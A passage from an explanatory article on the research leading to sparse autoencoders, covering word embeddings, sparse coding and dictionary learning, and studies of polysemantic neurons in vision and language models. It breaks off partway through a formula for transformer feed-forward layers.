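# Polysemantic neurons and sparse coding of word embeddings: the work that led to sparse autoencoders

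## Background: neurons, word vectors and sparse coding

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, is a method for writing vectors as sums of a few vectors from a learned set. For some years, researchers studied the two separately. Some found neurons in vision models, and later in language models, to which they could not assign a single meaning. Others used sparse coding to split word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, into parts that a person can interpret. The two lines of work came together in the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers now use to break the internal activity of language models into interpretable pieces.

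### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. If the layer has 512 outputs, the vector is a point in a space with 512 axes. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector, normally after the layer has applied a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

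A direction is a vector of length one in this space, and it need not lie along an axis. A neuron's own direction has a one in that neuron's coordinate and zeros everywhere else. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. For example, the activation vector (3, 0, 4) has the value 3 on its first neuron and the value 5 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

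Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, and often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. The term has proved hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

Some of the best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word embeddings. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) cite the example that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "queen". For this to work, the difference between "man" and "woman" must be roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so one can treat that difference as a gender direction.

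### How word2vec and GloVe make word vectors

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, often 300 numbers long. A program learns these vectors from the words that occur near each word in a large body of text. Word2vec, which Google released in 2013, offers two ways to do this. The first averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. The second, called skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict the surrounding words.

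Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out skip-gram in detail. Each word has two vectors, v for when it stands in the middle and u for when it is a neighbour. The model's probability that word o occurs near word c is

p(o | c) = exp(u(o) · v(c)) / Σ exp(u(w) · v(c)),

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the average log-probability of the neighbours that really occur in the text. Since the sum can have millions of terms, Mikolov and colleagues also proposed a cheaper substitute, negative sampling, in which the model learns to tell a true neighbour from a few randomly drawn words. They found 5 to 20 random words useful for small training sets and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones.

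GloVe starts from a table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted how often each word occurs near each other word and argued that the informative quantities are ratios. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were close to one (1.36 and 0.96). A ratio of probabilities becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, and differences are easy to express with vectors. GloVe therefore fits two vectors and two constants per word so that

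w(i) · w̃(j) + b(i) + b̃(j) ≈ log X(i, j),

where X(i, j) is the number of times word j occurs near word i. The fit minimises squared error, with a weight on each pair that is zero when the pair never occurs, grows with the count, and stops growing at a count of 100.

Neither method separates the senses of a word. Both give each spelled word a single vector, so the necktie, the drawn match and the act of fastening a knot all contribute to the vector for "tie". GloVe adds together the counts for all the senses of "tie" and fits one vector to the total. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of "apple", whose single vector has to represent both the fruit and the technology company. The layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead compute a contextual embedding, which varies with the sentence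 around the word.

### Where the axes matter

The skip-gram formula depends only on dot products between vectors, not on their individual coordinates, and rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product. For example, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is still 0.6, although the first coordinate of v has gone from 1 to 0. Rotating every vector in the embedding this way leaves all the model's predictions unchanged.

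More generally than rotation, one can multiply all the v vectors by any invertible matrix, and the u vectors by its inverse transpose, without changing the dot product between any u and any v. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that word2vec and GloVe both have this property, and *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the likelihood of a probabilistic embedding. A single coordinate of a word vector, such as the 17th, therefore has no meaning of its own. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), the space comes out in a random orientation on every training run, so researchers comparing runs rely on quantities that rotation does not affect, such as cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

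Carrington and colleagues also conclude that two embeddings can fit the text equally well but differ in which words are most alike. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve the angles between word vectors, but the other permitted transformations stretch the space unevenly and change those angles.

In a layer with a nonlinear function, the choice of coordinates matters. Suppose a layer computes (1, −1) and then applies ReLU, which gives (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical result about which invertible linear maps give the same result whether they are applied before or after ReLU. They are the maps that reorder the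 coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. For GELU, a smoother function that many language models use, only the reorderings have this property.

Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. In their usage, it makes sense to ask what a neuron in a ReLU layer means, but not what a coordinate in a word embedding means.

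The axes are mathematically special, but this does not show that training puts anything along them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained on images of handwritten digits and small colour pictures. Bird changed the activation function so that it acted along a new set of directions instead of the usual axes, with 48 directions in one network of 24 neurons. After training, the activation vectors clustered along the new directions or directly opposite them, and not along the standard axes. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity itself draws activations towards particular lines. However, the networks were tiny, and Bird had removed other influences, such as normalisation and regularisation, which might favour different lines in a larger model. The choice of optimiser may also matter, so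 the claim that an embedding's axes are arbitrary strictly covers only the model and its training objective, not the optimiser.

A privileged axis can still have several meanings, which is easy to confuse with the ambiguity of words. The difference can be shown in a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each word, with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. An ambiguous word such as "tie" is a row with several meanings, while a polysemantic neuron is a column with several meanings. The ambiguity of "tie" is part of English and doesn't depend on any network. A polysemantic neuron might respond to "Tuesday" and "violin", neither of which is ambiguous, and a different network trained on the same text might have no neuron like it. One leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

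A word's vector and a neuron's value each mix things we would like to separate, and the given axes do not separate them. Sparse coding is a way to look for directions that separate them better.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They conjectured that any natural image is made up of a few elements from a large set, and they wrote a program to learn that set. The program minimised the squared error in reconstructing the image plus a penalty that grows as activity spreads over many elements.

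Olshausen and Field trained 192 elements on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. Most of the learned elements were localised, oriented edge-like patterns, much like the patterns the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, did not produce such patterns. They also ran the program on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts. This second test requires knowing the true parts in advance, and nobody knows them for word vectors or for the inside of a language model.

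In the usual notation,

x = Da + e,

where x is the vector to explain, the columns of the matrix D are the learned vectors, a holds the coefficients, and e is a small error. D is the dictionary and each column is an atom. The code a is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

There are two common ways to enforce sparsity. One sets a limit k and minimises the error ‖x − Da‖² over all codes with at most k nonzero entries. The other, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and minimises

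½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|,

where a larger λ gives a sparser code and a larger error. With a fixed k every vector has the same allowance, whereas the L1 version can spend many atoms on one vector and few on another. Zhang and colleagues preferred the L1 version for word vectors on that ground, since words differ in how many elements of meaning they have.

In a small example, three atoms lie in a plane, each of length one and 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The codes (0.8, 0.3, 0) and (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) both give x = (0.65, 0.26), because the atoms add up to zero and adding 0.2 to every coefficient leaves x unchanged. Both codes have an error of zero, but their L1 sums are 1.1 and 1.7, so the L1 penalty is lower for the first code, which is also the sparser one.

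The dictionary in this example is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the vectors have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Zhang and colleagues learned 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word vectors, and Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used up to 3,000 for their main experiments. At most 300 directions in a 300-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, so the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary overlap. Many codes then fit the same vector, and one has to solve for the code because dot products with the atoms no longer give the coefficients. In the three-atom example, the dot products of x with the atoms are 0.65, −0.10 and −0.55, while the coefficients are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

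Many authors also require the coefficients to be zero or positive. Without this requirement, the same example has other solutions. Subtracting 0.3 from each entry of (0.8, 0.3, 0) gives (0.5, 0, −0.3), which produces the same x and lowers the L1 sum from 1.1 to 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 gives (0, −0.5, −0.8), which also produces x. All three codes use two atoms and so satisfy a limit of k = 2, but only (0.8, 0.3, 0) has no negative entries. Non-negativity also makes a code easier to read, because an atom can be added or left out but not subtracted to cancel part of another. Faruqui and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which non-negative representations were easier to interpret.

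As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it does not set to zero. With λ = 0.05, the best non-negative code in the example is (0.7, 0.2, 0). This code uses the right atoms, but it reconstructs (0.60, 0.17) instead of the target (0.65, 0.26).

Sparse coding with a squared error suits word embeddings because the orientation of the embedding space is arbitrary, and rotating all the data rotates the atoms but leaves the codes unchanged. Stretching the data unevenly, however, changes which errors count as large and can change the dictionary.

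### Learning the dictionary

So far the atoms were given, but in practice the program has to learn both D and the codes. It starts with a rough dictionary, perhaps random vectors or a sample of the data, and then alternates between two steps. First it holds D fixed and finds a sparse code for each vector in a batch. Then it holds the codes fixed and changes D to reduce the remaining error. It repeats these steps until little changes. The program must also limit the length of the atoms. Otherwise it could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

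With the L1 penalty, each step is a convex problem on its own, so any minimum the program finds is the best possible for that step. The combined problem is not convex, so the final dictionary may depend on the starting one.

FISTA is a method for the first step. It improves on an older procedure that moves the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then shrinks each one towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any smaller than that amount to exactly zero. In *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, Beck and Teboulle (2009) take the same step from a point extrapolated from the last two results. They prove that the gap to the best possible value then falls at least as fast as 1/n² after n steps, compared with the older guarantee of 1/n. Zhang and colleagues used FISTA to find the codes for 100 word vectors at a time, updated the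 dictionary once after each batch, and repeated this cycle about 200,000 times.

With a fixed k, finding the best code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough on large problems. Programs use approximations instead, such as choosing atoms greedily one after another. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) introduced the k-SVD algorithm in *K-SVD*, which combines such an approximation with a new way to update the dictionary. The algorithm updates one atom at a time. It gathers the examples that use the atom and computes what the other atoms leave unexplained in them. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the single atom, with new coefficients, that best accounts for the remainder. Aharon and colleagues warn that the algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution. They got better results when they replaced any atom that too few examples used with the example that the dictionary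 represented worst. They did the same with one of any two atoms that had become nearly identical.

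## Vision neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers first found neurons with several meanings in image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "bell pepper" to a photograph. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights produces a channel, a grid of values that shows how strongly one pattern is present at each position. The terms "neuron" and "unit" often refer to the whole channel in such a network.

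### Top images and optimised images

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the network on thousands of images, record the neuron's value on each, and look at the images with the highest values. Because these are real images, they show what activates the neuron in ordinary use. However, they don't show which part of an image causes the response. If a neuron's top images all show boats on water, either the boats or the water could be responsible. A short list can also miss some of the things the neuron responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a neuron whose top nine images are all human faces, although it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

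The other method makes an image from scratch. A program starts with random noise and calculates how to change each pixel's colour to raise the neuron's value. It changes all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats this many times. This is a better test of what makes the neuron respond, because features appear in the picture only if they raised the neuron's value. Without further constraints, though, the program mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs.

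In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert review the remedies. One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift and rotate the image a little before each step. A third is to add a second model that has learned what real images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts of them came from the network under study and which from the second model.

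Optimisation usually yields a single extreme example per neuron, which can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found an example in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The optimised picture for one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. That description also fitted a photograph that excited the neuron, which showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur. However, rewarding differences can add unrelated details to the pictures.

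### Are neurons better than random directions?

Both methods work for any direction in activation space, not only for single neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) to test whether neurons deserve special attention. They replaced a neuron's direction with a random vector v and looked for the images x whose activation vectors φ(x) had the largest dot product with v.

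Szegedy and colleagues ran the test on a network that classifies handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs, using images that neither had seen in training. Among the digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. They concluded that for inspecting a layer "the natural basis is not better than a random basis". They saw a parallel with word vectors, where directions carry meaning but single coordinates probably do not.

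The evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye, and Szegedy and colleagues did not report how many directions made sense. We might also expect coherent rows from almost any direction, because images that a network treats as similar have similar activation vectors. If one has an unusually large value along a random direction, the others will too, and they will fill the rest of the row. A coherent row may therefore show only that the layer places similar images close together, which is true whatever axes one chooses.

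Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its value exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They then compared the region above the threshold, M, with the region L that carries a given label. The score is the intersection over union,

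IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

which is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. A neuron counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This is less lenient than it sounds. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a neuron whose region lies entirely inside it scores only 0.05. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one detector.

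They also checked the labels against human opinion. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted the program's label for 71% of the neurons that had a clear interpretation, compared with 91% for labels written by other people. In the first layer, people accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the program's, partly because Broden has few concepts for describing simple patterns.

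In their main experiment, Bau and colleagues multiplied the activation vectors of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and the number fell as they gradually increased the rotation. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly.

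In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this by retraining the layers above. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

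The results of Szegedy and of Bau are compatible if Szegedy's is read as a claim about top images only. Top images cover only the extreme end of a direction's range, while the IoU takes in every position above the threshold across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the two measures disagree. After the rotation, their best direction for heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single neuron. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports from experience that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

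Network Dissection can only identify concepts that are labeled in Broden. It also counts only the best label for each neuron, so the count leaves out any second meaning. Zhou and colleagues mention one GoogLeNet neuron that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, but the count can include at most one concept for each. The rotation test compares neurons only with random directions, so a deliberate search might still find a set of directions that matches human concepts better than the neurons do.

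Later experiments that need no list of concepts also suggest that the neurons' axes are special. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks' activations matched significantly better along the original axes than along rotated ones, and larger rotations made the match steadily worse. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether later layers could learn to compensate for a random rotation, and concluded that the choice of axes matters but that no particular choice is needed to reach the same accuracy.

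### Neurons with several facets

Some neurons respond to images that look nothing alike because the images belong to the same category. A classifier's output neuron for "grocery store", for example, must respond to rows of fruit, a cashier at work and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called these the neuron's facets in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* and devised a way to picture them separately.

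Their program takes the roughly 1,300 training images of an output neuron's class and records a late layer's activation vector for each. It compresses these vectors from 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to two, and sorts the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, it averages the 15 images nearest the centre and starts the optimisation from this blurry average instead of from noise. For the "bell pepper" neuron, this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, a group of yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant.

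The starting image matters because optimisation tends to settle on one facet. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs that showed different facets, the result usually showed only one of them. For one hidden neuron, optimisation produced a yellow dog whether it started from an image of a photocopier or a truck. A single optimised image can therefore make a neuron with several meanings appear to have only one.

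Hidden neurons have no labels, so their facets were harder to interpret than those of output neurons. One facet gave a picture that looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. Its top 15 images included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might be the best description. They thought the clusters behind such pictures might be impure, so that each starting image already mixed several things, or the neuron might really combine different concepts. They tried two other methods of tracing which parts of an image excite a neuron, but neither could settle the question.

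### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

*Feature Visualization* gives a clearer case in unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated varied pictures to activate this neuron, they got cats and foxes, but also cars. They took such examples as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One objection is that the neuron might detect a property these things share. For instance, eyes and headlights are both pairs of shiny round shapes.

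Olah and colleagues answer that the optimised pictures contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the neuron detected only a pair of shiny circles, the program could raise the neuron's value by drawing shiny circles, and adding whiskers or fur would not raise it further. Photographs could not support this argument, because a photograph of a cat's face contains whiskers whether or not the neuron responds to them.

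The argument makes a simple shared shape unlikely, but it can't rule out every shared property. "Unrelated" is a human judgement, and someone may find a relation later, as happened with the turtle and the diver. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a network may represent concepts that people have no words for, so it describes polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective.

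Olah and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several distinct cases, and polysemantic only if those cases are unrelated. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right. It is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because both cases are views of the same thing. Olah and colleagues found that the network builds this neuron from two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which run over three layers and inhibit each other. The dog-head neuron then takes input from both, which they call "unioning over cases".

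The wiring alone may not show whether a neuron responds to related things. A neuron that adds an input for left-facing dogs to one for right-facing dogs has the same form as a neuron that adds an input for cats to one for cars. To tell the two neurons apart, one has to know what the things their inputs represent have in common in the world.

ResNet-50, a later image classifier than InceptionV1, also has such neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

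### One weight, twenty-five connections

Besides labeling neurons, Olah and colleagues hoped to read the algorithms that a network uses directly from its weights, by studying small groups of connected neurons that they call circuits. In one of their examples, a neuron that detects short curves connects to a neuron in the next layer that detects longer ones. The connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the large positive weights lie along a curve. So the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. The weights can be read this way because each of the two neurons has one known meaning.

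Suppose a neuron that responds to cats and cars has a positive weight to a neuron that responds to sofas and roads. The weight might be useful because cats lie on sofas, or because cars drive on roads. It also connects cats to roads and cars to sofas, which may be useless, and other weights may have to cancel the effect. Changing the weight for one of these four pairs changes it for the other three. If each neuron responds to five things, there are 25 pairs, and Olah and colleagues point out that one cannot consider them individually. This is why they regarded polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to their programme.

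They traced a car detector whose output the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs, and suggested that networks do this because it saves neurons. But a shortage of neurons isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic.

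Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" a network, so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure ones. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues did this for some neurons in ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). Channel 1660 in the layer they studied responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. The researchers replaced this channel with two, one without the incoming weights that matter mainly for cauliflower and one without those that matter mainly for clocks. A third channel subtracts what the two new channels have in common, so that the network's output stays the same.

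To find such channels, Hesse and colleagues look for ones that matter to two classes and compare the inputs that matter for each class. They count a channel as polysemantic if the two input patterns have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Clocks and cauliflower scored 0.47, just below the threshold. Across all the channels that met the criterion, the new channel for the first class reached on average 114% of the original activation on images of that class and −9% on images of the other. The new channel for the second class reached 125% on images of its own class and −21% on images of the first.

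The two responses come largely through different inputs, which is evidence against a shared property, or at least against one that the preceding layer already detects. But the criterion could also pick out a neuron that responds to two views of the same thing. If left-facing and right-facing dogs were separate classes, the mirrored pathways behind InceptionV1's dog-head neuron might well give a similarity below 0.5.

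### Describing a neuron with a formula

Network Dissection gave each neuron one label, but one label cannot describe a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used logical formulas instead. The program starts with single concepts such as "water" and joins them with AND, OR and NOT. At each step it extends the ten best formulas, scores the results by IoU and keeps the best ten. For one neuron it found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

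Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was expected, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same regions, but in some cases the formulas also corrected mistakes. For example, Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

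Mu and Andreas could not tell from the formulas alone whether their parts belonged together, so they inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. The meaningful neurons included 28 whose formulas looked like arbitrary lists. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three objects have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the program listed objects that have them. Some of the polysemantic neurons might likewise detect a property that neither Broden nor the two researchers had a name for.

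The formulas' average IoU of 0.099 leaves much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained, as Mu and Andreas acknowledge. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search which keeps only the best few formulas at each step may miss the best one overall. The formulas also describe only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to find separate formulas for several ranges of activation.

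Mu and Andreas also asked whether neurons with better explanations are more useful. The scene classifier was somewhat more accurate on images that activated well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. There, the well-explained neurons tended to follow crude rules, such as responding to particular words, that are easy to describe but too simple for the task.

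### Neurons in CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the half of the model that processes images. One neuron near its output responds to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider". A neuron for the colour yellow also responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon".

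These neurons respond to inputs that look almost nothing alike but share a subject, so Goh and colleagues call them extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. They compare the neurons to topics, with each neuron responding to things that one would expect to lie close together in a word embedding. On this view, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on how loose a connection one accepts between its inputs. For example, the Spider-Man neuron also responds to photographs of spiders, which are related to the superhero by name and costume.

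Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can make the range of things it responds to seem narrower than it is. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

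To see how common such neurons are, the team classified a sample of 50 from the final convolutional layer, using top images, optimised images and pictures of words. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

### How common are polysemantic neurons?

In small samples of neurons, 31% in ResNet-18 and 18% in CLIP were polysemantic. Allowing for sampling error, the ranges are roughly 23% to 39% and 7% to 29%, so the two networks may not differ. The studies also used different criteria. Mu and Andreas, whose images came with a fixed set of labels, might have counted a neuron as responding to unrelated objects even if Goh and colleagues would have accepted those objects as one topic.

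Researchers have since tried to replace human judgement with automatic scores, most of which measure how similar a neuron's strongly activating images are to one another. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts a neuron's examples into two groups and measures how far the groups differ in meaning. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) lets the number of groups vary. The vast majority of the neurons that scored high on its index in one late layer split best into two or three groups. One channel's top image patches divided about 54% to 44% between two visibly different kinds. These neurons were already selected for being easy to split, so the figures give no overall rate. They do suggest that the five meanings in the example of 25 connections may be more than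 usual.

Such scores depend on the tool that measures similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score that compares every pair of images in a large set and gives more weight to pairs that activate the neuron strongly. A separate network turns the images into vectors for the comparison, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score changes greatly with the choice of network. Some networks give all images vectors that point in similar directions, which makes neurons seem to have purer meanings than they otherwise would. Such a score can rank neurons within one experiment, but a percentage based on it would partly reflect the measuring network.

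Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how neurons change as networks get larger. They ran pairs of separately trained networks on the same images and correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. They kept the neurons that were each other's best match and called them Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had very few such matches.

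In vision models of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier value. As the networks grew, the Rosetta neurons also became more selective and closer to having a single meaning, while the other neurons remained less selective.

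Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for a limited number of neurons. In their model, as networks get larger, more of the most useful features get neurons largely to themselves, but the number of less useful features sharing the other neurons grows faster. Two networks are likely to learn the same highly useful features but may mix the others in different ways, which would make the mixed neurons hard to match. Larger networks would then have more neurons with a clear meaning, but also a larger proportion without one. The matching procedure does not measure that proportion directly, though, because a neuron with a single meaning can also lack a match if the other network represents that meaning with several neurons.

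## Language-model neurons with several meanings

The vision neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces and car fronts, and researchers also found neurons with several meanings in networks that process text. In an image, a program can change a pixel's colour slightly to see whether a neuron's value rises. Words don't allow such small changes, so researchers have studied language-model neurons mostly by looking for the passages of real text that activate them most.

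### Quotation marks, line lengths and sentiment

The first results were encouraging. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in either Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux kernel. They examined LSTMs most closely. These networks read one character at a time and carry a list of numbers, called memory cells, from each character to the next. At every step, the LSTM computes separately for each cell how much of the old value to keep and how much to add, so the axes matter here as they do in a ReLU layer.

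Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a passage by a cell's value at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1, to see what the cell tracked. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break, so the cell worked as a line-length counter. Another switched on inside quotation marks. Other cells tracked comments in the code, the conditions of "if" statements, or the depth of indentation. During training, error signals passed back through only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned from short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

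These pictures show that readable cells exist, but not how common they are. Colouring alone also can't show whether the network uses a cell in its predictions.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, did test this for one unit. They trained a type of LSTM with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. To measure what it had learned, they fitted a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' values. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which favours using few units, and they found a single unit that tracked sentiment by looking at its weights.

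Radford and colleagues then tested the unit on IMDB film reviews. Its final values fell into two separate groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, which were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1.

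The accuracy figures show that nearly all of the network's usable information about sentiment is in one unit, but they do not rule out that the unit also responds to something unrelated. There would be few chances to notice such responses because the training text consisted entirely of reviews.

### Several patterns per neuron

Transformers soon replaced LSTMs as the usual language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process the vector at each position separately. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes

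FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

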